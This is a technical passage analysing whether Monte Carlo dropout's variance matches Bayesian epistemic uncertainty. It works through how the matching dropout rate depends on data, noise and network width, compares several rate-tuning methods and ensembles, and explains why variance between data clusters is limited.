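A classifier converts its score to a probability using a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Suppose dropout gives the score a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its value. At a score of 2, the probability is 0.88 and its standard deviation is about 0.0105. At a score of 4, the probability is 0.98 and its standard deviation is about 0.0035, a third as large, even though the score fluctuates twice as much. If training on more data makes the classifier's scores more extreme, its reported uncertainty can fall for this reason alone.

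The length of training also varied with the amount of data. Every run made 150 passes through its own subset in batches of 48 images, but each pass took about 2,867 weight updates on the full dataset and only three on the smallest subset. Networks compared after the same number of passes therefore differ in how much they were trained, by up to roughly a thousandfold, as well as in how much data they saw.

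For a given subset of images, the standard deviation fell at first, reached its minimum after roughly 30 to 50 passes, and then rose slowly until the end of training. A posterior variance depends on the data and the model, not on how long the optimiser runs. The standard deviation followed the error on new images much more closely, and Hauke and colleagues present it as a signal of how well the network generalises. Generalisation is useful to measure, and more data usually improve it. But to match a posterior, the standard deviation would also have to shrink by the right amount as data are added. In a model with a fixed number of well-determined parameters, a thousand times as much data should reduce it by a factor of about 32.

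Results on other image tasks are less regular. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) trained fully connected networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout fell as the training set grew. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it neither rose nor fell consistently, and there was an unexplained irregularity at around 500 examples. Ensembles were also inconsistent on CIFAR-10, so dropout can't be the only cause. *B-BACN* (2023), which applies Monte Carlo dropout to images of cracks, reports that the epistemic variance did not strictly shrink towards zero with more data, and that the expected behaviour is easier to reproduce on toy datasets than on high-dimensional ones.

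### Noisier data

Verdoja and Kyrki tested the effect of noise directly, by training their 500-weight linear network on a second, noisier dataset as well. Both sets of 3,200 targets came from a normal distribution with mean 10, but the standard deviation was 1 in the first and 10 in the second. The posterior variance σ²/n is a hundred times larger for the noisier set, at 0.031 compared with 0.0003. The dropout variances were:

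| Dropout rate q | Formula | Measured, σ = 1 | Measured, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

The noisier targets raised the variance by 31 per cent at the lower rate and by 16 per cent at the higher one. Verdoja and Kyrki treat the noise as having no effect, but sampling error is far too small to explain this rise or the excess over the formula at σ = 1. A chance difference in the mean of the targets does not explain the rise either, because the mean has a standard error of 0.18 in the noisier set, and a shift of that size would change the variance by less than 4 per cent.

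Unequal weights, the likelier cause of that excess, could also explain the rise. If the weights scatter around their common value, the dropout variance exceeds the formula by Kq(1 − q) times the variance of that scatter. The measurements imply that the weights had standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.011 at the two dropout rates for σ = 1, and 0.018 and 0.020 for σ = 10. The two rates agree closely, as expected if noisy targets made the weight updates more erratic and training stopped before the weights had evened out. This explanation is inferred from the published variances, and could be tested by finishing the training with smaller steps, which should remove most of the excess.

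Even at face value, a rise of a sixth or a third is small for a hundredfold change. The linear result does not hold for every network, however. Djupskås and colleagues found that the dropout variance increased significantly with noise in a small non-linear network.

Verdoja and Kyrki also conclude that the amount of data, n, has no effect, but they did not vary it. They used 3,200 targets for every linear network and 32,000 samples for every non-linear one. The support for this conclusion therefore comes from the algebra, Lemma 1 and the regression plots by Osband and colleagues.

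### Three datasets with the same reported uncertainty

The size of the resulting error depends on the dataset. Suppose the one-layer network has K = 500 and q = 0.2, and that it learns from three sets of readings, each with a mean of exactly 10. With negligible weight decay, the trained weights are the same in all three cases, and so is the dropout standard deviation of 0.22. The correct value is σ/√n, assuming a vague prior:

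| Readings n | Noise σ | Correct standard deviation | Dropout standard deviation | Dropout variance ÷ correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 3,200 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 32 | 10 | 1.77 | 0.22 | 0.016 |

In the first case, the variance is 160 times too large and would be right for 20 readings instead of 3,200. In the last case, it is about 63 times too small and would be right for 2,000 readings instead of 32. Dropout at a given rate is therefore neither overconfident nor underconfident in general.

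The middle case is nearly right by coincidence. Someone who tested the method only on that dataset would find the standard deviation just a quarter too large and might reasonably adopt q = 0.2. That setting would fail badly if the instrument improved or the number of readings fell.

### The matching rate

For this network, the dropout rate that gives the correct variance has a simple formula. Setting the approximate dropout variance equal to the posterior variance,

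(ȳ²/K) · q/(1 − q) = σ²/n

and solving for the odds of dropping a unit gives

q/(1 − q) ≈ Kσ²/(nȳ²), or equivalently q ≈ Kσ²/(Kσ² + nȳ²)

The matching rate rises with network width and noise, and falls with the amount of data and the size of the prediction. It is about 0.0016, 0.135 and 0.94 for the three datasets above, so no single rate comes close to working for all of them.

The formula is of no direct use for estimating the uncertainty of a rod's length, because anyone who knows σ and n can calculate σ²/n without a network. What it does show is how the matching rate has to move. With σ = 10, ȳ = 10 and K = 500, it changes with the number of readings as follows:

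| Readings n | Odds of dropping a unit | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15.6 | 0.94 |
| 320 | 1.56 | 0.61 |
| 3,200 | 0.156 | 0.135 |
| 32,000 | 0.0156 | 0.015 |

The dropout rate that matches epistemic uncertainty falls with every new batch of data. It is 0.83 with 100 readings, 0.71 with 200, and 0.56 with 400. The best weights depend on the rate, so the network must be retrained each time the rate changes. An agent that gathers its own data would have to keep adjusting the rate and retraining. Osband and colleagues prove that in a simple choice between two options, the agent's regret grows linearly if the rate stays fixed.

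Sometimes no dropout rate matches the posterior standard deviation. The exact dropout variance is ȳ²·ab/(a + b)², where a = K(1 − q) and b = q. Since ab/(a + b)² is at most one quarter, the dropout standard deviation cannot exceed half the size of ȳ. With ȳ = 0.1 and σ = 1, that limit is 0.05, and the posterior standard deviation is larger until there are 400 readings. Before then, even the best rate leaves the network overconfident. Very high rates also distort the prediction. In the case with 32 readings, the exact matching rate is still about 0.94, but the mean output at that rate is 9.7 instead of 10.

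A more common difficulty arises when one network predicts several quantities. Suppose it has two outputs without biases, one with a mean of 10 and the other with a mean of 1, and each has 3,200 readings with σ = 10. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.18 for each. The matching dropout rate is 0.135 for the first output and 0.94 for the second, because the odds of dropping a unit must vary inversely with the square of the mean. If both outputs use the same 500 units, they have to share one rate. At 0.135, the second output has a standard deviation of 0.018, a tenth of the correct value. At 0.5, the first is about 2.5 times too large and the second about four times too small. No shared rate can match both, because the dropout standard deviations stay in a ratio of ten to one while the correct values are equal.

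## How the rate is tuned, and what each method matches

In a deep network, users have to tune the dropout rate against something they can compute, such as held-out error or the evidence lower bound. The best rate for each of these targets may be far from the rate at which Monte Carlo dropout matches epistemic uncertainty.

### Grid search on held-out data

The usual method is grid search. The user trains a network at each of several dropout rates, scores each one on validation data (examples held back from training), and keeps the rate with the best score. In Gal and Ghahramani's version, the score is the log-likelihood of the validation outcomes. If the network predicts a value ŷ with total variance v, and we treat the prediction as Gaussian, an outcome y scores

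−½ ln(2πv) − (y − ŷ)²/(2v)

The first term penalises a large variance, and the second penalises errors that are large for the stated variance. When v is the same for every example, the score is highest when v equals the mean squared validation error. Since v is the dropout variance plus 1/τ,

best dropout variance = mean squared validation error − 1/τ

The validation error includes the noise in the outcomes. If 1/τ equals the true noise variance, dropout only has to account for the error in the network's average prediction. If 1/τ is too small, a higher dropout rate improves the score by making up for the missing noise.

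In an experiment in *Deep Insights*, Gal trained networks with four hidden layers of 1,024 units on a one-dimensional regression dataset, at dropout rates from 0 to 0.75. With the noise precision τ fixed at 50, the network without dropout could not cover the scatter of the data. Raising the rate improved the test log-likelihood until the network began to underfit at 0.75. With τ = 10, a rate of 0.5 gave a worse test log-likelihood than no dropout.

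The best dropout rate changed because the user assumed a different amount of noise. At τ = 50, the root mean square test error was roughly 0.36 or more, which is a variance of at least 0.13. The assumed noise variance was only 0.02, so dropout had to account for the remaining variance of at least 0.11. A τ of 10 assumes a noise variance of 0.10, which leaves about 0.03 for dropout if the errors were of similar size. The data were the same in both cases, so they provided the same information about the function.

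Even with the correct noise term, the likelihood gives little help in choosing the dropout rate when noise makes up most of the total variance. In the earlier example of a one-layer network with 500 units, a rate of 0.2 and 3,200 readings with σ = 1, the dropout variance of 0.05 is 160 times too large. This makes the total variance 1.05 instead of 1.0003, which lowers the expected log-likelihood by only about 0.0006 per reading. The difference in log-likelihood has a standard deviation of 0.033 across readings, so it would take about 13,000 validation readings, four times as many as the network trained on, for the expected difference to reach two standard errors.

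A higher likelihood on new data can also accompany a less accurate approximation to the posterior. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a straight line to 100 points, using a model that wrongly assumed constant noise. They started with an accurate approximation to the posterior and inflated its variance in steps, and the likelihood of new data rose as the approximation got worse. The 95 per cent interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07 under the exact posterior and −0.29 to 1.99 under the approximation with the highest likelihood, which therefore no longer ruled out a slope of zero.

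In another example, Deshpande and colleagues used the likelihood to tune a setting of an approximate inference method, much as users tune a dropout rate. The setting with the best likelihood gave the worst approximation, with an interval about 30 times as wide as the exact one. Even when the model was correct, some inflated approximations had a better likelihood than the exact posterior with ten data points. The likelihood measures how close the predictions come to the process that generates the data, and with little data even the exact posterior may predict that process poorly. Deshpande and colleagues accept that the problem should disappear for a correct model as the data grow, and they regard the likelihood as a reasonable score when prediction is the goal.

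Some users choose the rate by accuracy instead. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes a grid search over the dropout rate and weight decay, in which accuracy peaked at dropout rates between 8 and 18 per cent. The paper uses 12.5 per cent because that rate gave the highest accuracy. But accuracy depends only on which class has the highest average probability, so two networks with the same averages would be equally accurate even if the spread between passes were ten times larger in one.

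The chosen rate also depends on the task. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports a search over rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for language models answering mathematical questions, using 100 examples for each pair of model and dataset. The best rate varied by model and dataset, and for four of the five models it was higher on the hardest dataset than on the other two.

Grid search also takes a lot of compute. Testing five candidate rates in each of four layers means training 625 networks, one for each combination. Gal and colleagues observed that researchers therefore tried only a few values, and that most computer vision models kept the rate at 0.5.

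### Optimising the rate with the evidence lower bound

A cheaper approach is to adjust the rate during training, along with the weights. This needs an objective that includes the rate, and Gal and colleagues pointed out that choosing one is not trivial, because the aim is good epistemic uncertainty and not the best performance. They chose the evidence lower bound. With its sign reversed and divided by n, the bound gives this loss for a network with one dropout layer:

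loss = −(average log likelihood) + (1 − q)l²‖M‖²/(2n) − (K/n)·H(q)

The last term matters now that the rate can vary. The entropy H(q) is zero at q = 0 and largest at q = 0.5, so this term pushes the rate towards 0.5. Its weight is K/n, so it has more influence in wide networks and less with large datasets.

The optimal rate falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, because the entropy term vanishes. For linear regression, *Deep Insights* proves that the remaining loss is lowest at q = 0, as long as the inputs help predict the outcome. The proof does not cover how fast the rate falls.

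The simplest case shows the speed. Suppose there is one weight m, every input is 1, the noise has unit variance and the prior is a standard normal. Twice the negative of the bound is then, up to a constant,

Σyᵢ² − 2(1 − q)nȳm + (1 − q)(n + 1)m² − 2H(q)

The best weight is m = nȳ/(n + 1) at every rate, which is also the exact posterior mean. Substituting it leaves

Σyᵢ² − (1 − q)n²ȳ²/(n + 1) − 2H(q)

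Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the odds of dropping the weight:

q/(1 − q) = exp(−n²ȳ²/(2(n + 1)))

The dropout variance is q(1 − q)m², and the exact posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). For ȳ = 1:

| Readings n | Optimised rate | Dropout variance | Exact variance | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.068 | 0.167 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 0.0086 | 0.091 | 0.13 |
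| 20 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.048 | 0.056 |

These figures are calculated from the thesis's objective; Gal does not report them. The optimised rate changes in the right direction but far too fast, and after 20 readings the dropout variance is about 700 times too small.

The cause is that a dropout mask can only set the weight to zero or leave it at m. The exponential in the formula is the height of the exact posterior at zero relative to its peak at m, so the optimised rate divides the probability between the two values in proportion to these heights. With 20 readings, zero is 4.4 posterior standard deviations from the peak. As the number of readings n grows, the share of the probability at zero falls exponentially, while the posterior variance falls only as 1/(n + 1). In this example, the optimised dropout variance is at most 45 per cent of the exact variance for any n and ȳ.

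With many weights, the optimised rate can be far too high instead. For K equal weights that share one rate, the same steps lead to

q/(1 − q) ≈ exp(−nȳ²/(2(1 − q)²K²))

when n and K are large. The rate appears on both sides, so the equation has to be solved numerically. The exact version of this equation gives the following for K = 500 and ȳ = 10:

| Readings n | Optimised rate | Dropout variance | Exact variance | Dropout ÷ exact |
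|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.031 | 6 |
| 320 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.0031 | 52 |
| 3,200 | 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.00031 | 210 |
| 32,000 | 0.0016 | 0.00033 | 0.000031 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000000004 | 0.00001 | 0.00004 |

The entropy term counts every weight, whereas the fluctuations that dropout causes partly average out over the weights. The optimised rate therefore stays near 0.5 until nȳ² is comparable to K², and then falls sharply. It crosses the matching rate at around 46,000 readings, going from much too high to much too low. At 3,200 readings, the optimised rate of 0.25 is further from the matching rate of 0.0016 than the arbitrary 0.2 used earlier.

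Gal had doubts about this use of the bound. In the experiment with four hidden layers, the bound and the test log-likelihood rose and fell together at τ = 50 and τ = 20. At τ = 10, however, a rate of 0.5 gave a higher bound than no dropout but a lower test log-likelihood. *Deep Insights* offers several possible reasons. The prior may have had too much influence because there was too little data for such a large network, and the two agreed again when Gal repeated the experiment with 50 million data points. The prior may also have been unsuitable. Finally, the terms of the bound that involve only the rate could be wrong, because matching ordinary dropout training fixes only the terms that involve the weights.

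The remaining explanation is that the rate may be part of the model rather than a variational parameter. Changing a variational parameter changes the approximation but not the model, so a higher bound always means a smaller divergence from the posterior. If the rate is part of the model, changing it also changes the posterior being approximated, and a higher bound no longer guarantees a closer approximation. Gal left the question open but found some support for this explanation in a model whose prior gives each row of weights a chance of being exactly zero. In that model, the dropout rate depends partly on a setting of the prior.

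### Concrete dropout

Concrete dropout is Gal and colleagues' method for minimising this loss by gradient descent. The obstacle is that a mask entry is either zero or one, so a small change in the rate usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The gradient of the output with respect to the rate is then of no use. They replaced each entry with a value that varies smoothly:

z = sigmoid((1/t)·(ln q − ln(1 − q) + ln u − ln(1 − u)))

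Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, t is a constant set to 0.1, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the unit's output by 1 − z. With q = 0.2, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of about 0.000001, which keeps the unit, and u = 0.9 gives 0.9997, which removes it. z passes 0.5 at u = 0.8, so the unit is still removed about 20 per cent of the time. A small change in q now causes a small change in z, which gives the optimiser a usable gradient, so each layer can learn its own rate in a single training run.

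Gal and colleagues first tested the method on points from the line y = 2x + 8 with unit noise, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. With ten points, the learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer. With 10,000 points, they were between 0.2 and 0.4. An earlier run, reported in *Deep Insights*, ended with rates between 0.1 and 0.2. The estimated noise approached its true value as the number of points grew.

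The epistemic uncertainty also fell, but by less than a factor of two over a thousandfold increase in data. The standard deviation plotted on Gal and colleagues' conference poster stays between about 0.45 and 0.80. For a straight-line model with a vague prior, the typical posterior standard deviation at the training inputs is √(2/n), which falls from 0.45 at ten points to 0.014 at 10,000. A large network's posterior should be wider, because the network can represent many other functions. But with unit noise, averaging only five readings would give a standard deviation of 0.45. The slow decline is consistent with the calculation for 500 weights, in which the entropy term keeps the rate high until there is a lot of data relative to the network's width.

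On MNIST, Gal and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. As the training set grew, the learned rates fell to zero in the first two layers but changed relatively little in the third hidden layer and the output layer. Accuracy was 98.6 per cent, the same as with hand-tuned dropout. Wider networks learned higher rates in every layer except the first, as the factor K in the entropy term would suggest. A layer with a rate of zero contributes nothing to the reported uncertainty, yet the first layer of the 512-unit network has about 400,000 weights, which 50,000 training images could hardly determine exactly.

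They also compared methods on nine regression datasets from the UCI repository, a standard collection of test problems, and ranked four methods by test log-likelihood. A lower average rank is better:

| Method | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Hand-tuned dropout | 2.56 |
| Concrete dropout, before the final noise fit | 3.56 |
| Concrete dropout, after the final noise fit | 2.44 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 1.44 |

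Learned dropout rates did worse than hand-tuned ones until a final step refitted the noise precision τ. The two then ranked about equally, given standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4 in the ranks. The refit changed neither the dropout rates nor the prediction errors. On a building energy-efficiency dataset, the refit alone raised the log-likelihood from −2.30 to −0.84, above the −1.48 for hand-tuned dropout. The ranking therefore depended heavily on the aleatoric term and is weak evidence about whether the learned rates gave the right epistemic variance.

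The method had its clearest practical success in labelling every pixel of road scenes. The mean squared gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.0401 without dropout, 0.0316 with a hand-tuned rate of 0.2 and 0.0296 with learned rates. The standard measure of overlap with the correct labels rose slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4 per cent. Training reached similar rates from starting values between 0.05 and 0.5. Learning the rates replaced a compute-heavy search with one training run and gave slightly better calibration. This calibration still concerns the total uncertainty in the labels, not epistemic uncertainty alone.

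The two calculations above lend some support to Osband and colleagues' reply that a learned rate doesn't guarantee accuracy or speed. In both, the bound is at its optimum and the rate tends to zero as the theory requires, but the variance is wrong by factors of hundreds while the rate is falling.

The implementation can also prevent the learned rates from depending on the amount of data. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, a network with 25 Concrete dropout layers started with a rate of 0.10 in each layer and learned rates from 0.078 to 0.143. But the software multiplied the entropy term by a constant 0.001 instead of a weight that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. The data term was a relative error averaged over the examples, and the weight decay was also constant, so duplicating the training set would change neither the objective nor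 the best rates. Osband's lemma about duplicated data therefore applies to these learned rates as it does to a fixed rate.

### Dropout added after training, and rescaled variances

Choosing a rate is harder for the networks in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, which use dropout only at prediction time. A network trained without dropout can lose only a few units before its accuracy suffers. On images of crowds, the error in counting people grew so quickly with the rate that only rates between 0.001 and 0.01 were usable. Rates that low barely change the output, so the variance was far too small for the errors.

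The proposed remedy is to multiply the variance by a constant C, calculated from validation data:

C = average of (squared error ÷ dropout variance)

The user tries several dropout rates, calculates for each the scaling factor C that maximises the validation likelihood, and keeps the best pair. On eight UCI datasets, rescaling prevented the collapse in likelihood at very low rates. It was less successful at calibration. On most of the crowd datasets, the gap between the nominal and actual coverage of the prediction intervals averaged more than 0.3. Adjusting C further to make the coverage right on average reduced the gap but slightly lowered the likelihood.

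This formula has no separate noise term, so the rescaled variance has to match the whole squared error. For 3,200 readings with σ = 1 and a dropout variance of 0.05, C is about 20 and the rescaled variance is 1.0. This is a good estimate of how much the next reading will vary, but it is 3,200 times too large as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Matching the posterior variance would take a factor of 1/160, so rescaling increases the variance when it should decrease it.

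Subtracting a known noise variance from the squared error first would solve this in principle. In this example, though, the remainder is 0.0003, and reducing the sampling error to that size would take about 20 million validation readings. The subtraction is more practical when noise is low or training data are scarce, because the epistemic part is then a larger share of the error.

*CLEAR* (2025) criticises Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles for adding the epistemic and aleatoric parts in a fixed one-to-one ratio. Either part can be on the wrong scale, and a single factor applied to the total cannot correct both.

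### Rates set by information loss or by entropy

*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) sets a different dropout rate for each layer and each input at prediction time, without using labels. Its algorithm applies dropout to a layer and estimates the mutual information between the layer's signals before and after dropout, which measures how much one reveals about the other. If the information lost exceeds a chosen threshold, the algorithm lowers the rate; otherwise it raises the rate. It repeats this up to 30 times per layer. Layers with redundant signals end up with higher rates than layers in which every unit matters.

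This protects accuracy well. On images of kidney cells, a network that was 68 per cent accurate without dropout kept that accuracy at a threshold of 0.05, but fell to 53 per cent with a constant dropout rate of 0.05. Part of that fall is probably because Zeevi and colleagues added the dropout layers to networks that were already trained. On prostate scans, the calibration error for one zone was 0.0049 at a threshold of 0.10, compared with 0.0107 for the best competing dropout scheme. However, at the same threshold, the method was slightly worse at covering the boundaries of liver tumours.

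The user still has to choose the threshold, and Zeevi and colleagues set it equal to the dropout rate of the competing methods. A higher threshold gives more variance, just as a higher rate does. The calculation depends on n and σ only through their effect on the trained network. The method can therefore distribute a given amount of disturbance sensibly, but it cannot find the amount that matches a posterior.

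*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* describes a search over the dropout rate and other settings with three general-purpose optimisers. The optimisers minimise the classification loss plus the predictive entropy, which is high when the predicted probabilities are evenly divided between the classes. On an artificial two-class problem at its lowest noise level, the search reduced the calibration error from 7.2 per cent to between 3.4 and 3.7 per cent. The stated aim is high entropy for wrong answers and low entropy for right ones, but the formula as written penalises entropy for every example. With two of the three optimisers, average entropy fell for both right and wrong answers at all three noise levels. Penalising all uncertainty can help an underconfident network, as this one may have been, but it would make an overconfident network worse.

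### Comparisons with ensembles

Ensembles need no dropout rate, because their epistemic uncertainty is the spread between the predictions of separately trained networks. Gillis and Trappenberg consider ensembles the gold standard among practical methods, though they require several training runs.

Recent results mostly support that ranking for image classification. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 was 95.2 per cent accurate with a calibration error of 0.007, against 93.6 per cent and 0.021 for Monte Carlo dropout. The ensemble's members also disagreed more with each other than the dropout passes did. On heart sounds, the ranking depended on the network design. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.314 for ensembles and 0.328 for dropout with one design, but 0.222 for ensembles and 0.210 for dropout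 with another. Both orderings held at every type and level of added noise. Neither method was well calibrated, and the differences between them were small compared with the errors themselves.

In the crash simulation study, networks predicted how far a point on a bumper beam moves during an impact. Bands of two standard deviations should contain the true position about 95 per cent of the time. They contained it 100 per cent of the time with Concrete dropout, but only 42 per cent with an ensemble of ten networks. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.9 per cent against 4.5 per cent for dropout. In two of the five test runs, however, nine of its ten networks predicted nearly the same, slightly wrong path, and the spread between networks cannot reveal an error they share. Five runs are few, and coverage of 100 per cent suggests that the dropout bands were somewhat too wide.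 *CLEAR* points to an earlier experiment in which an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was also far too small, although it varied sensibly across the inputs. An ensemble is therefore not a safe substitute for the true posterior when tuning a dropout rate.

All these comparisons score predictions against outcomes. In the crash study, the outcomes come from a simulator without measurement noise, so coverage tests the epistemic estimate, though against the actual error rather than a posterior. Where outcomes are noisy, predictions can score well even when the epistemic variance is the wrong size. Djupskås and colleagues tuned their networks' settings and gave the loss function the true noise level, then faulted dropout because its variance did not resemble the noise. But a dropout variance that matched the noise would be the wrong size for epistemic uncertainty, except by coincidence.

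Deshpande and colleagues recommend more direct checks, such as testing the method on models simple enough for the exact posterior to be computed, or comparing it with a long run of an established sampling method. They also suggest simulation-based calibration, which draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them, and checks whether the inferred distributions contain the true parameters as often as they should. The equivalent check for Monte Carlo dropout would compare the predictions with the known function behind each simulated dataset and require training a new network for each one.

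## What a well-chosen rate still gets wrong

A dropout rate that gives the right variance on average can still give the wrong variance at nearly every input. The posterior variance is small where training data are dense and large where they are sparse. In the formula (q/(1 − q)) Σ cₖ² for dropout on the last hidden layer, only the units' contributions cₖ vary with the input, so changing the dropout rate only at sampling time multiplies the variance by the same factor everywhere. Retraining at a new rate also changes the contributions, but the user can't control where the variance rises or falls.

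Suppose the posterior standard deviation is 0.1 near the data and 1 in a gap between them, while the dropout variance is the same at every input. If half the inputs of interest lie in the gap, the average posterior variance is 0.505. The dropout rate that matches this average gives a standard deviation of 0.71, which is about seven times too large near the data and 29 per cent too small in the gap. Held-out examples usually come from the same regions as the training data, so tuning on them would at best give a standard deviation of about 0.1, a tenth of the correct value in the gap.

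Concrete dropout learns a rate for each layer but uses the same rates at every input. Zeevi and colleagues vary the rate with the input, partly because rates fixed during training cannot adapt to new kinds of data. Raising the rate from 0.01 near the data to 0.5 in the gap would multiply the variance by about a hundred if nothing else changed. But their algorithm sets the rate by the information lost in each layer, and that loss need not depend on how far an input is from the training data.

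### One hidden layer

For one simple type of network, no combination of rate and weights can produce the right shape. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2020), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved this under three assumptions:

- The network is fully connected, with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise.
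- Dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs.
- The masks of different units are independent.

The dropout variance is then a convex function of the input, so along a straight line between two clusters of data, it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two ends.

The proof is short. The output is

f(x) = Σ dₖwₖψ(aₖ(x)) + b, where ψ(a) = max(0, a)

Each aₖ(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and only the mask entries dₖ are random. Since they are independent,

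variance of f(x) = q(1 − q) Σ wₖ²ψ(aₖ(x))²

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative multipliers is also convex.

Suppose a network has two hidden units with outputs ψ(x) and ψ(−x), both with an output weight of 1, and the data are clustered at −1 and 1. The variance under dropout is q(1 − q)x². At a dropout rate of 0.2, this is 0.16 at each cluster and zero halfway between them. Raising the rate to 0.5 increases the variance at the clusters to 0.25 but leaves it at zero at the midpoint.

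The argument does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so a better optimiser or a different weight decay would not help. A separate rate for each unit would not help either, because the multipliers would still be non-negative. The argument does require independent masks, because correlated masks add covariance terms that can be negative. *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that correlates the dropout noise, and the method's uncertainty did rise between two clusters.

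Applying dropout to the inputs as well removes the convexity of the variance, but the variance is still limited at the origin, which is the centre of the data when inputs are standardised. In a supplement to their paper, Foong and colleagues proved that, for any set of points surrounding the origin, the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance among those points.

A convex variance can be correct, as it is for the exact posterior of a straight-line model, so Foong and colleagues had to check what the exact posterior of a one-layer network looks like. They used a network with 50 hidden units and two clusters of points in a plane. For reference, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. These gave almost indistinguishable results, with far more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Dropout at a rate of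 0.05 gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at the data. Across the plotted region, the standard deviation reached about 10 for the Gaussian process, 9 for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.2 for dropout.

They also trained a one-layer network to match a target variance with a hump in the middle, instead of using the usual objective. The dropout variance came out almost constant, too low at the hump and too high on either side, because it must be convex and a nearly flat line is about as close as a convex curve can come to a hump.

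The restriction comes from approximating the distribution of the weights in this way, not from Bayesian inference for neural networks itself. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) describes a method that uses distributions over functions instead. On a similar two-cluster problem, its predictions were suitably uncertain in the gap between the clusters.

### Deeper networks

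With two or more hidden layers, the restriction disappears in principle. Foong and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide network can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous, non-negative variance arbitrarily closely over a bounded region. This holds at every dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1, provided dropout does not act on the inputs.

Their construction uses a pair of units in the second hidden layer that always receive the same signal, a(x), and have output weights of +1 and −1. The pair cancels when dropout keeps both units or removes both. When it removes only one, the output shifts up or down by a(x). The average shift is zero and its variance is 2q(1 − q)a(x)², so the network needs only to learn

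a(x) = √(h(x)/(2q(1 − q)))

to produce a desired variance h(x). The other units supply the mean, with enough duplicates to average out their own fluctuations. For a variance of 1 in the gap, a(x) must be 1.77 there at a rate of 0.2 and 1.41 at a rate of 0.5. The rate therefore does not limit which variances such a network can represent. What matters is which weights training finds.

The result is false at any depth if dropout is applied to the inputs. With a single input, dropout removes it with probability q, and the network's output then doesn't depend on the input's value. If the standard deviation is below ε at two input values, the mean predictions there can differ by at most 2ε√(2/q). At a dropout rate of 0.2, a network whose mean predictions range from 0 to 10 must have a standard deviation of at least 1.58 at one or both of those extremes, however much data it was trained on.

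Foong and colleagues compared trained dropout networks with the Gaussian process at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. The networks had one to ten hidden layers of 50 units, a dropout rate of 0.05, and weight decay set to suit the prior. Dropout was often overconfident between the clusters, with a standard deviation about a tenth of the Gaussian process's. It was somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and greater depth did not help. A narrower prior tended to reduce the overconfidence between the clusters but increased the underconfidence at them.

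The dropout rate was not tuned, so a higher one might have reduced the overconfidence in the gap. But if it raised the variance everywhere, it would also have worsened the underconfidence at the data.

In another experiment, Foong and colleagues started networks with two hidden layers from weights that already produced the correct hump. They gradually switched to the standard objective and trained for another 100,000 steps. The hump disappeared, which suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause.

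The loss suggests why. At a fixed rate, it is the training error plus the weight decay, and neither term falls when the variance in a gap rises. Removing the cancelling pair would reduce the weight decay without worsening the fit, so a network that minimises the loss cannot contain such a pair. Learning the rate adds the entropy term H(q), but this depends only on the rate, not on where the variance appears.

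### A gap in one dimension

The convexity theorem does not cover the networks with two hidden layers in which Djupskås and colleagues found a nearly constant variance, with a dropout rate of 0.15 at prediction time. They generated their data from the curve

f(x) = sin(4x) + r₀ + r₁x + (r₂ + ½)x²

with random coefficients r₀, r₁ and r₂. The inputs ranged from −1.3 to 1.3, with none between −0.5 and 0.5. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

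All three methods followed the true curve better with more data points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had bands that were narrow near the data and wider in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout band did not widen noticeably in either place. Four networks trained from different random starting weights gave different mean predictions, but their variances behaved the same way.

A test with two inputs had a similar result. The training data left out a region where the target surface had ripples. The Gaussian process gave higher uncertainty in that region than elsewhere. Dropout made large errors there, but its variance was the same as elsewhere, even though it was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500.

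Combining the predictions of dropout networks with different starting weights gave a band much more like those of the two Bayesian models. The variance of the combined predictions has two parts:

combined variance = average dropout variance + variance of the networks' mean predictions

The first part, which comes from dropout, is nearly flat. The second, which comes from disagreement between the networks, grows in the gap, where there are no data to constrain them. The improvement therefore comes from the ensemble. The shape was even closer when the networks were trained without dropout, which is consistent with this.

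### Noise and the untuned rate

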